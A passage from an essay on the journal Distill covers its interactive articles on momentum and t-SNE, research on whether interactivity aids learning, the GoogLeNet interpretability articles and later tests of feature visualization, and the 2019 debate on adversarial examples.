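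All this assumes that the slope is known exactly, but in practice programs estimate it from a small random sample of the data, which adds noise. Goh shows that a smaller step-size reduces the noise but slows progress, while more momentum makes the errors accumulate. Three years later, in October 2020, Facebook AI's *A deeper understanding of the role of momentum in non-convex optimization* still described the theory of this noisy case as poorly understood. It noted that the best earlier theory had rated momentum *worse* than going without it, contrary to experience. Goh's exact account of a simplified problem is useful for intuition but doesn't fully explain why momentum works on real networks.

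### Misreading t-SNE

A picture of a handwritten digit is a list of hundreds of numbers, one per pixel, so each picture is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008 to draw such points on a flat page while keeping close neighbors close. t-SNE scatters the points at random and then moves them gradually. All the points repel one another, but each is also attracted to the points that were its nearest neighbors in the original data. A setting called *perplexity* is, loosely, a guess at how many close neighbors each point has. Low values emphasize local detail, and higher values show more of the overall arrangement.

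Researchers like t-SNE because it often separates data into striking clusters. To find out which features of these plots to believe, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran it on artificial data whose true shape they knew. They demonstrated several misreadings:

- Cluster size. They made two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size. It adjusts its measure of distance to the local density, so it expands dense clusters and contracts sparse ones. The data was two-dimensional to begin with, so the distortion can't be blamed on squeezing many dimensions into two.
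- Distance between clusters. They placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the plot showed this well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. When they used 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good picture. Real data usually has clusters of different sizes, and there may be no single setting that suits them all.
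- Random noise. They drew 500 points from one featureless cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot showed dramatic clumps that meant nothing. A researcher who was adjusting the setting to bring out structure might well have stopped there and announced a discovery.

The plot of the same noise at a perplexity of 30 was fairly accurate, although the spacing of its points looked suspiciously even. In 100 dimensions, nearly all the points of such a cloud lie at about the same distance from its center, spaced out as if on the surface of a sphere.

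"How to Use t-SNE Effectively" also shows the effects of stopping too early, when the clusters still look pinched, and of running the program only once. With points arranged along a knotted loop, five runs at a perplexity of 2 produced an unbroken circle twice and different broken shapes three times, while five runs at a perplexity of 50 looked identical. Van der Maaten pointed out a problem with setting the perplexity higher than the number of points, and the article has included an explanation since 18 October 2016.

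"How to Use t-SNE Effectively" advises readers to run the algorithm until the picture stops changing and then compare several perplexities. The page's interactive diagrams run the actual algorithm, so readers can watch the layouts form. But the misreadings it warns about are mostly visible in rows of finished plots, one for each perplexity, which would work almost as well on paper. The article is persuasive because of its choice of examples. For instance, readers can learn that clumps may be meaningless by seeing them in data known to be random, without using a slider.

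It is hard to tell how much interaction contributed to Distill's success in explaining ideas, because the articles on momentum and t-SNE also had a designer's help, close editing and unlimited space for examples, which an ordinary paper usually lacks. The t-SNE article was clear, but analysts still commonly misread t-SNE plots by using them to judge how far apart clusters are.

### The research behind the format

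The fullest case for interaction that Distill published is "Communicating with Interactive Articles" (September 2020), by Fred Hohman, Matthew Conlen and colleagues. They studied 60 interactive articles, many from newspapers, and connected the techniques in them with research on education, journalism and visualization. Conlen reprinted the article as a chapter of his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*.

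"Communicating with Interactive Articles" credits the format with five advantages: it can connect readers emotionally with data, let them play with a system, prompt them to reflect, adapt to them personally, and hide detail until they want it. Some of these rest on well-established findings. People remember material better when they are quizzed on it, especially if they get the right answer afterwards, and better still if the quizzes are repeated over time. Explaining something to oneself also helps. The New York Times has published charts on which readers draw their guess at a trend before seeing the real line, and experiments by Kim and colleagues found that predicting in this way improved recall. Learners also do better when they can take a lesson in small segments at their own pace.

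The findings on animation are more mixed. Several early studies favored it, but critics argued that the animated versions had often contained more information than the static ones. Later work did find that animation helps people follow how one chart changes into another. Layout also matters. One study found that readers preferred slideshows and scrolling graphics to a traditional static article, and another found that readers understood slideshows better than scrolling.

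Conlen cites large effects from the wider research on learning with words and pictures. Hohman was more cautious in an interview with Storybench, a website about digital journalism, claiming "a moderate boost in information retention". The two estimates needn't conflict, since Hohman was describing retention and the large effects were on people's ability to apply what they had learned to new problems. But much of the evidence concerns single techniques, such as quizzes or short segments, some of which would work in a printed textbook. Neither the momentum article nor the t-SNE article contains a quiz or asks readers to predict a result before showing it. They let readers adjust a model's settings, and the chapter supports that technique more with examples than with experiments.

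Hohman, Conlen and colleagues admit that little research has directly tested whether interactive articles help people learn. They explain that large publishers don't share their data, and that people may read differently in a laboratory.

### What readers did with the controls

One objection to interactive articles is that most readers won't use the controls. The New York Times said that only a fraction of its readers interacted with anything on the page, and suggested that designers move away from interactivity.

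Distill published only one figure on how many readers used its interactive features, and it covers notebooks. By August 2018, 6,000 people had opened a notebook, about 3 percent of those articles' readers, which implies around 200,000 readers in all. Distill's editors saw notebooks as the third stage of a progression from reading, through interactive diagrams, to new experiments, some of which took only minutes. The editors did not report how many people ran or changed the code after opening a notebook, or how many used the diagrams in the articles.

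There is better data on three other articles. Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019), in *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles on the Web*, recorded how people scrolled and what they clicked in more than 50,000 visits. One article taught musical rhythms and another taught guitar tuning. The third, a beginner's guide to dimensionality reduction (the family of methods that includes t-SNE), is the closest to a Distill article. Conlen's thesis gives these figures, with completion rates for people on desktop computers:

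| | Musical rhythms | Dimensionality reduction | Guitar tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits recorded | 10,000 | 7,055 | 55,193 |
| Median time, desktop | 86 seconds | 116 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Median time, mobile | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Reached the end, desktop | 73% | 76% | 45% |

Many readers used the controls. On desktop computers, 85 percent of the rhythm article's readers played the rhythms, typically 16 times. But readers used some controls far more than others. In the guitar article, the median reader plucked the strings of a large virtual guitar 22 times, while only 2 percent of readers adjusted a more advanced demonstration of how two slightly different notes interfere.

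The guide to dimensionality reduction had a slider that changed the layout of a set of artworks. The median reader never moved it. Most readers who did dragged it all the way to one end, and only about 5 percent of readers alternated between moving the slider and looking at individual artworks. At the end of the guide, readers could click buttons to compare three methods, including t-SNE. Of the desktop readers who got that far, 41 percent didn't click to see another method, so they missed part of the explanation.

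Conlen concludes that readers will use a control if it is central to the story, and that an author shouldn't hide anything essential behind one. By this standard the momentum article is well designed. Its sliders control the quantities the text discusses, and the main results are also written out as formulas. A reader who ignores every slider can still follow the argument, but won't get much feel for the ripples.

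These figures measure engagement, not understanding. A reader who plucks a string 22 times may be learning to tune a guitar or just enjoying the sound. Two minutes is also very little time to understand dimensionality reduction. This complicates the model of effort in *Research Debt*, because if a typical visitor to a Distill article left as quickly, only a minority of the journal's readers would have saved any real effort. Distill's readers may have been more patient, since most presumably had a professional interest in the subject, but the journal didn't publish reading times.

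### Controlled studies of understanding

To find out whether interaction improves understanding, researchers have to give similar people the same content with and without it, then test them. *exploRNN* (2020) made this comparison for recurrent neural networks, a design for handling sequences. One group learned from an interactive tool and the other from a page with identical text. The text group recalled terms better. The tool group showed what the researchers cautiously called a first indication of deeper understanding, and rated the material 12.71 percent less difficult.

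The lower difficulty rating may mean that the tool made the subject easier to understand. But the researchers also suggest that step-by-step interaction can give people an illusion of knowing, and that readers who found the text hard may have worked harder at it. If so, an interactive article could leave its readers more satisfied but slightly worse informed. Practice is another possible explanation, because people have far more experience learning from text than from interactive diagrams.

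Movement by itself doesn't seem to help. *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models* (2022), an online study of how to explain a method for protecting personal data, found that animated illustrations worked no better than static ones. The animations played automatically, and participants couldn't pause or replay them. The researchers cited earlier evidence that control over the pace makes an animation effective. They also noted that the accompanying text contained all the critical information, which left little for the animations to add.

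Most of the newer experiments involve material that a language model has written or adapted, and they usually change several things at once. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025) evaluates Learn Your Way, a system that turns a textbook chapter into slides, quizzes and other formats. Students spent most of their time on a version of the text divided into short sections, each followed by questions. The researchers think this version probably contributed to the learning they measured. That agrees with the older findings on quizzes and segments, but provides little evidence about sliders.

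In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read static and interactive summaries of health research and took comprehension tests scored out of 12. *ReLay* reported a benefit from the interactive summaries. However, everyone read the static summaries first, so participants had practice by the time they reached the interactive ones, which were also significantly shorter. Either difference could have raised the scores, and the researchers acknowledge the problem with the order.

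*Explorable Proofs* (2026) comes closest to the kind of explanation Distill published. One group could try examples in a written mathematical proof and see the values at each step, while a comparison group could ask a chatbot questions. The first group answered comprehension questions more correctly and in more detail, and an instructor more often preferred their descriptions of the proofs. They tried an average of 10.8 examples each, while the comparison group asked an average of 2.8 questions. The researchers offer several explanations, including the novelty of the interface and the brevity of the examples. They also suggest that the quick pace of interaction may have mattered more than the formal mathematics behind it, which would be encouraging for articles that let readers try many settings quickly. But both groups had something interactive, so the study doesn't show that an explorable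 proof helps readers more than a well-written static one.

Researchers who build these systems often describe the evidence more confidently. *Evaluating Interactivity* (2026), a paper on assessing AI-generated interactive explanations, states in its review of earlier work that learners in science and mathematics benefit more from interacting with dynamic models than from static ones. That may well be true of classroom simulations, which students typically use as part of a lesson, but it is weaker evidence about web articles, which people read for as long as they like with nobody to suggest what to try next.

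None of these experiments used a Distill article, but they make it reasonable to believe that a well-chosen interactive model helps readers who use it, more with understanding how a system behaves than with remembering terms. The size of the benefit is unknown. Authors can also learn from building the model, as Goh did. Only a few anecdotes support this, but it fits the claim in *Research Debt* that explaining an idea well is part of the research.

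### Aging pages and excluded readers

The drawbacks of interactive articles are easier to establish than the benefits. Conlen notes that a single Distill article often took several hundred code changes over months. An interactive page can also break within a few years as browsers and programming libraries change, whereas a PDF from the 1990s usually still opens.

Conlen's thesis shows what readers lose without interaction. Because it is a PDF, he had to replace the interactive figures from the Distill article with still pictures. Nine of the thesis chapter's 20 figures have captions describing what readers could do in the original, such as clicking on a map to hear birdsong. The text still includes an instruction to click two buttons that explain the symbols in an equation, but there is nothing to click in the PDF.

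Hohman and Conlen had tried to prevent such losses at the Parametric Press, an interactive magazine they helped to found. With each issue, they also saved every article as a web archive file, which packages the page and its code so that a reader can download it and play it back without the original website. This protects an article if the server shuts down, but not entirely from changes in browsers, since the old code still needs software that can run it.

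Interactive articles can also shut out disabled readers. Graphics that move as the page scrolls give some people motion sickness. Authors have to do extra work before screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people, can handle an interactive diagram, and even then the diagram may not be much use. A blind reader can listen to a description of Goh's convergence rates but can't watch the ripples change. An author could turn the ripples into sound, the kind of approach Conlen mentions, but would have to redesign the diagram. Conlen calls accessibility an open problem. Phones cause similar but milder problems, because a diagram designed for a mouse and a wide screen has to work with a thumb and a slow connection.

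Producing several versions of an article from the same source is a partial remedy. Conlen's Fidyll software can turn one file into an interactive article, a version with little motion, a slideshow, a video and a PDF. Readers can choose the format that suits them, and the PDF remains if the interactive page stops working. Such software could also make the missing experiment much easier to run. A journal could show the interactive version to half its readers and the static one to the rest, then ask both groups the same questions.

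## Interpretability articles, 2017 to 2019

Between November 2017 and March 2019, Distill published three articles in which Chris Olah, Ludwig Schubert and several colleagues tried to find out what one neural network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), had learned. GoogLeNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "fireboat" and "labrador retriever". It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and won the classification task in ImageNet's annual contest in 2014.

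GoogLeNet is a *convolutional* network, so it runs the same detectors on every patch of the image. Researchers call each of these detectors a *channel*. A neuron is strictly one channel at one position, but people often use "neuron" for the whole channel.

### Making a picture of what a neuron detects

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) studied what neurons respond to by making images from scratch, so that whatever appeared in them would be there because it raised a neuron's activation. Another method is to search a collection of photographs for those that activate the neuron most, but a photograph contains many things at once. If the top photographs all show boats, the neuron may be responding to the boats or to the water around them.

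The method is training turned around: it leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. It starts with an image *x* of random noise and repeats one step:

new *x* = *x* + *α* × (slope of the activation at *x*)

This is gradient descent with a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so it increases the activation. Each pixel's slope shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the activation, and *α* is again the step size.

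The same procedure works for a channel, a whole layer or one of the network's output classes. GoogLeNet computes a score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Raising a class's score gave better pictures than raising its probability. The usual explanation is that the program can raise the probability of "labrador retriever" by removing evidence for every other breed, without making the image any more like a labrador.

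But following the recipe literally produces an image full of *high-frequency* noise, in which the brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next, rather than a recognizable picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compare this noise to an optical illusion for networks, because the neuron responds strongly to it although nothing like it occurs in photographs. They didn't fully understand why it forms. Part of the reason seems to be that GoogLeNet shrinks the image as it goes, by skipping positions or keeping only the largest value in each small block. When the program works backward from the neuron to the pixels, it therefore adjusts some pixels more than their neighbors, in a checkerboard pattern. The noise also seems to be related to *adversarial examples*, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them.

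Most earlier work on the problem added *regularization*, a constraint that favors natural-looking images. The simplest kind penalizes differences between neighboring pixels or blurs the image slightly after every step. This removes noise, but it also discourages real edges. The strongest kind uses a second model, trained on photographs, to allow only realistic images. This gives the most lifelike results, but makes it hard to tell which parts of the image came from the neuron and which from the second model.

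Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mainly used random transformations. Before each optimization step, their program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, enlarged or shrank it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions no longer raises the activation reliably after these changes, while a dog's ear remains recognizable after a small rotation.

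They also changed how the program stored the image, which they considered probably their biggest technical contribution. A program can store a two-pixel picture as two brightness values, or as their average *m* and a number *d* for the contrast between them, so that the pixels are *m* + *sd* and *m* − *sd*, where *s* is a fixed number. Both versions can describe every possible picture. But if *s* is 0.1 rather than 1, a change in *d* has a tenth of the effect on the pixels, so the slope in the direction of *d* is a tenth as steep. Each step then changes *d* a tenth as much and the contrast a hundredth as much, while the average moves as fast as before.

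The program stored a full-sized image as the strengths of waves of different frequencies (a Fourier transform), scaled according to how much of each frequency natural images contain. This made broad shapes build up faster than fine detail. The program treated color similarly, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. With this change and the random transformations, the program produced the vivid images throughout the article in 2,560 steps.

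Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert left open why storing the image differently changes the final result, since the highest activation is the same in either description. The new description may only help the program reach the same result faster. They found some support for this, because ordinary gradient steps kept improving the image for as long as they ran them. But the new description also reduced the noise when they switched off every other remedy, which suggests that it steers the program toward different images.

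A single picture can still mislead, because it shows only one extreme example of what the neuron responds to. One channel's picture had eyes and downward curves, like the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then made several pictures at once, with an added term that favored differences among them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond to fur. Photographs that activated it supported this guess, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. But favoring differences can also put unrelated things into a picture.

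Another channel responded to cats, foxes and cars. Neurons like this are called *polysemantic*, and they were a serious problem for understanding a network one neuron at a time. An alternative was to study combinations of neurons. For example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. But a layer has endless combinations, and the researchers said they had almost no idea how to choose the meaningful ones.

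### From one neuron to one decision

In "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", published in March 2018, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues combined feature visualization with two other techniques to explain why a network labeled a particular photograph "labrador retriever". Feature visualization alone shows what a neuron detects, but not why the network chose a label.

For a given photograph, each layer produces a block of activations, with two dimensions for the position in the image and a third for the channel. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, so the researchers put a picture of what each channel detects next to its number and sorted the pairs by activation strength. They call this a *semantic dictionary*. At the ear in a photograph of a labrador, a reader sees pictures of floppy ears and fur instead of channel indexes. The researchers chose pictures over words because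 GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the ear's droopiness, length and surroundings.

The next technique is *attribution*, which estimates how much each detection contributed to the label:

effect ≈ activation × (slope of the class score with respect to that activation)

Researchers most often apply attribution to pixels and display the result as a heatmap called a *saliency map*. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues objected that a single pixel means little by itself, and that such a map covers only one class at a time. They applied attribution to the hidden layers, between the pixels and the label, to estimate how much a feature such as an ear had affected the label. If a floppy-ear channel has an activation of 3, and each extra unit would raise the labrador score by 0.2, the estimated effect is 0.6. In one of their diagrams, readers can point at a channel to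 see where in the photograph it was active, then click to see which channels in lower layers contributed to it and which in higher layers it supported.

By this stage there is far too much to look at, because a layer can have hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons. The last technique, *matrix factorization*, sorts them into a few groups. Write the activations as a table *A*, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. The program looks for two much smaller tables, *S* and *D*, with no negative numbers, such that

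*A* ≈ *S* × *D*

If the programmer asks for six groups, *D* has six rows, each describing a combination of channels that tend to be active together. *S* records how strongly each group appears at each position. The reader then has only six groups to look at, but some information is lost, and the groups apply only to that photograph. The programmer can choose which information to keep, for instance by factorizing the attributions instead of the activations to explain the label.

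Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues described these interfaces as speculative and devoted a section to whether people should trust them. One worry was that a neuron might mean different things in different photographs, as polysemantic neurons clearly do. Another was that attribution can depend on the arbitrary order in which activations change. If a score is the product of two activations that both rise from 0 to 1, the first to rise has no effect and the second appears to cause the whole change. The researchers argued that this doesn't matter between neighboring layers, where the calculation is close to a weighted sum. Their only evidence for layers further apart was their own experience that the results were fairly consistent. They didn't test whether people who used the interfaces formed correct beliefs about the network.

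### A map of a million activations

The interfaces of 2018 explained one photograph at a time. A gallery of channels covers the whole network, but it leaves out how channels work together. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of the combinations that the network actually uses. They made one for a layer in four steps:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network and record the activations at one random position in each. This gives a million lists of perhaps 512 numbers.
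2. Use UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to place the lists on a flat page with similar ones close together.
3. Draw a grid over the page and average all the lists in each cell.
4. Use feature visualization to make an image that would produce each average, and label it with the class that it most supports.

The result looks like a map. In a middle layer, animal heads fill one corner. Fur is below them, followed by legs and feet, then bare ground, which gradually turns into beaches and open water. Text and people are on the other side.

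Readers can compare layers to see how the network builds a class. In the middle layer, sand and water occupy separate areas, both of which support "sandbar", and in a later layer a single area combines them. The middle layer's evidence for "fireboat" is windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" more strongly, so the water matters for telling the two apart.

Distill's guide to t-SNE had already given readers reasons to be careful with such maps. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the layout depends on the settings, that a badly chosen grid can hide features by averaging them away, and that a smooth path across the page may not be smooth among the original activations. They also tried clustering the activations without flattening them first, but found the resulting images "subjectively worse". The design of an atlas is therefore partly a matter of taste, and a stronger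 argument for atlases is that they led to predictions about the network's mistakes.

The best of these predictions came from comparing the evidence for "grey whale" with the evidence for "great white shark". The shark evidence included an image that resembled a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also the red stitching on a baseball. The network seemed to be using one detector for both. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top classification changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

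"Activation Atlas" (2019) reports that an image classification network appeared to recognize a scuba diver's air tank with its detectors for steam locomotives. The article therefore predicts that adding something like a locomotive to a picture of a snorkeler would change the network's label from "snorkel" to "scuba diver".

To check that these weren't lucky examples, the researchers tried sets of ten patches, each on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two out of five photographs, and in about half when the researchers used the most effective size and the best of the four corners. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check whether it worked merely by covering part of the whale.

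The patches could easily have failed, so their success is good evidence that the atlas can reveal something true about the network. It is weaker evidence of how often the atlas does so, because Carter and colleagues chose the comparisons, tested only one network and took the photographs from its training data. They acknowledge that many comparisons don't suggest a useful patch. Noodles, for example, were less effective at making the network classify a frying pan as a wok. Patches designed by a computer would have fooled the network far more reliably, but they wouldn't have shown why it was fooled.

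### Looking past the chosen examples

Feature visualization is hard to assess from a PDF, because a researcher who prints six neurons tends to pick six that look good, and readers can't tell whether the others are equally clear or nonsense. "Feature Visualization" has an appendix with a picture of every channel in GoogLeNet. According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short post announcing the article, the pictures progress from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects. Readers can look for this progression in the appendix, and can also find the channels that don't seem to show anything in particular. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that they "cherry-picked" the details that distinguish fireboats from streetcars, but they added a diagram in which readers can explore many other classes through several layers.

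Readers could also run the code. Along with "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", Olah and Satyanarayan announced Lucid, the team's software for feature visualization, and notebooks that reproduce the article's images. The atlas article came with a notebook for comparing any two classes, so readers could look for other examples like the baseball one.

One skeptical reader with the code can find an error that affects everybody, even though few of Distill's readers opened the notebooks. Ordinary papers can also link to code and extra images.

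### Testing whether the pictures inform people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) at the University of Tübingen tested how well feature visualizations help people predict which images activate a channel in GoogLeNet. In each trial, participants saw reference images for one channel, some that activated it very strongly and some very weakly. These were either synthetic images, made with the method from "Feature Visualization", or photographs from ImageNet. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

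In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic images, so these images contained useful information. With photographs, which the researchers included as a simple baseline, the same participants chose correctly 92 percent of the time. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

The second experiment had 23 participants and varied the number of reference images:

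| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strong and nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment: nine strong and nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment: one strong | 64% | 73% |

With the full set of images, the result for photographs hardly changed between the experiments, but the result for synthetic images fell by ten points. How useful synthetic images are may depend more on the viewer than it does for photographs. People who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't, so expertise didn't explain the difference. Many papers print a single synthetic image, but participants shown only one were wrong more than a third of the time.

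Borowski and colleagues also compared channels that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had picked out as easy to interpret with channels chosen at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only ten participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that the hand-picked channels weren't wildly unrepresentative. The comparison was possible partly because the Distill article had such a large appendix. The team also thanked Olah for answering questions on the journal's Slack workspace.

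One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the participants were tested on photographs. The researchers replied that this is the right test, because people mostly want to know how a network handles real images. But it doesn't address the main argument for synthetic images, which was that they separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Suppose a neuron responds to boats, and a participant wrongly believes that it responds to water. If the boats in the test are all on water, the participant will still choose the right photograph. To catch the mistake, the experiment would need boats on land, or something like a baseball pasted onto a whale.

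The test was also easy, because one photograph activated the channel about as strongly as possible and the other about as weakly as possible. Participants would presumably have done worse on the ordinary photographs in between. The experiments also had no condition that showed both kinds of reference image together, although "Feature Visualization" had used photographs to check what the synthetic images suggested.

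Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested the network's response to synthetic images instead of people's. If a synthetic image for "cat" captures how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as a photograph of a cat throughout the network. They measured this similarity in each layer of GoogLeNet, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes.

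The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Where it was close to 0, the network's response to a photograph of a cat resembled its responses to the synthetic cat and to a picture of a pizza about equally. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a synthetic cat may well have strange colors and textures. But the mismatch extended into middle layers, where Olah and his co-authors had described detectors for parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

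The experiment used the output classes, whereas the Distill articles relied mostly on channels in the hidden layers, which have fewer layers before them in which the paths could diverge. So the result doesn't directly show that the picture of a fur detector is wrong, but it does count against the common assumption that if an image activates a neuron very strongly, it must do so for the same reasons as a photograph.

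Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are completely misleading, while it classifies photographs almost as before. They then proved a more general limit. Suppose a researcher knows which images give a neuron's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. For any other image, the researcher can guess the halfway point, and the error will be at most

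(highest − lowest) / 2

For neural networks in general, no other way of using this information guarantees a smaller error, because there is always another possible network with the same two extreme images that behaves very differently in between. Even the easier task of telling whether an image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value can't be done with a guarantee. Guarantees require strong extra knowledge about the neuron, such as that its activation changes linearly with a single input number.

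The proof is compatible with the 82 percent in the Tübingen experiment. It rules out a guarantee that covers every possible network, but GoogLeNet is one network, trained on photographs, and its neurons evidently behave regularly enough for people to make decent predictions. Without a guarantee, researchers have to check each interpretation separately. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and they advise combining it with other methods. The baseball experiment had already combined methods in this way four years earlier. The synthetic image suggested that the network was confusing baseballs with sharks' teeth, and the researchers confirmed this with real photographs.

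### How much of Distill was about interpretability

By 2021 some readers thought of interpretability as Distill's main subject. Issue #63 of the machine learning newsletter *Dynamically Typed* described Distill as the journal "that focuses on AI interpretability".

Distill published 41 articles, counting every article within a thread but not the editors' two announcements or the two pages that only introduce a thread. Seventeen of the 41 were about interpretability, meaning that their main subject was what a trained network computes internally or a method for finding that out. The table's classification is based on the titles and descriptions on Distill's front page and on two lists that include the thread articles, *Distill 2020* and *Distill 2021*, from the online paper index ML Anthology. The last column counts articles written or co-written by Olah, Carter or Satyanarayan, the three editors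 in 2018. This count could be too low if anyone else became an editor later.

| Year | Articles | On interpretability | With an editor as author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2017 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2019 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 2021 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 41 | 17 | 21 |

Four articles are borderline. They cover a tool for visualization and art, interfaces that use a network's internal representations, a network that imitates handwriting, and a debate about adversarial examples. Including them would bring the total to 21, or about half.

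The newsletter's description fits the last two years much better than the first four. Through the end of 2019, only four of 20 articles were about interpretability, including the three on GoogLeNet described above. In 2020 and 2021, 13 of 21 were. Nine of those belonged to the Circuits thread, a collection of invited short articles. Without that thread, a quarter of the journal's articles would be about interpretability.

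Editors helped to write 14 of the 17 interpretability articles, compared with seven of the other 24, and Olah was an author of all 14. The other three interpretability articles were by Andreas Madsen, on memory in networks that handle sequences; by Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, on a setting used in attribution; and by Mingwei Li, Zhenge Zhao and Carlos Scheidegger, on visualizing how networks change. Distill's interpretability articles therefore came mainly from Olah and his collaborators. Researchers elsewhere were working on the subject, but either they rarely submitted their work to Distill or it was rarely accepted. The two critical tests of feature visualization didn't appear in Distill.

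These figures strengthen Kent Anderson's complaint about editors publishing in their own journal, but they don't show that the reviews were lenient. All three GoogLeNet articles had outside researchers as acting editors: Ian Goodfellow, Justin Gilmer and Phillip Isola. Each article also had three reviewers, some of whom signed their reviews. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they couldn't have published "Feature Visualization" without Goodfellow. The arrangement protected the journal's independence, but it usually kept Olah from judging articles on interpretability, the subject Distill published most, because he was nearly always an author. He probably knew more about the subject than any other editor.

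## Published debate and open-ended threads, 2019 to 2021

Despite their unusual look, the GoogLeNet articles were finished papers, peer-reviewed before publication. In 2019 and 2020 Distill tried two looser formats. A *discussion article* published comments on someone else's paper, with replies from that paper's authors. A *thread* collected short articles on one narrow question and stayed open to new ones.

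### Features that people can't see

Most researchers had thought *adversarial examples*, subtly altered images that networks misclassify, were aberrations caused by flukes in the training data or by the large number of pixels an attacker can change.

In May 2019 six researchers at MIT proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019). They argued that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that help to classify them. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network learns these patterns along with the visible ones, and an attacker can fool it by changing them.

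They defined a *feature* as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is *useful* if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average, so the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *robust* if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed, within a fixed limit, to every image. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust.

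Suppose a feature equals 0.3 for every cat and −0.3 for every dog, and an invisible change to the pixels can move it by 0.5. On ordinary photographs the feature identifies the animal perfectly. But an attacker can push a cat's value down to −0.2, and then the feature indicates a dog.

To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They took each training image, say a dog, and picked a new class at random, say "cat". They altered the image very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then changed its label to "cat". To a person, the resulting photographs have the wrong labels. They trained a new network only on these photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones.

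The new network reached 63.3 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original images. The labels were unrelated to what a person could see in the pictures, so the network must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for real photographs.

They also ran a harder version in which the new label followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for instance, was labeled "cat". This makes the visible content actively misleading, because a network that learns to label dog-like images "cat" will get every ordinary dog wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9 percent with random labels and 64.4 percent with the fixed rule.

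Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples *transfer*, meaning that an image designed to fool one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the relabeled images. The designs that learned the most from these images were also the easiest to fool with attacks aimed at the original network, as one would expect if the networks relied on similar non-robust features.

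If networks rely on features that people can't see, then explanations that people can understand, including those in Distill's own articles, must leave out part of what the networks do. Ilyas and colleagues cited "Feature Visualization" among the methods that hide such features by favoring images that make sense to people. Olah, who co-wrote that article, organized Distill's discussion of their paper.

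### Comments with replies

On 6 August 2019, three months after the MIT paper came out, Distill published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). It contained six comments by six people, with a reply to each. Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher who discussed other people's papers on his blog, had suggested the format to Distill. Olah and Ludwig Schubert approached some researchers because they were already investigating the MIT results, and others because they were experts on the subject. Each comment had its own DOI, so commenters could list their work on a CV as a publication, which ordinary reviewers can't do with their reports.

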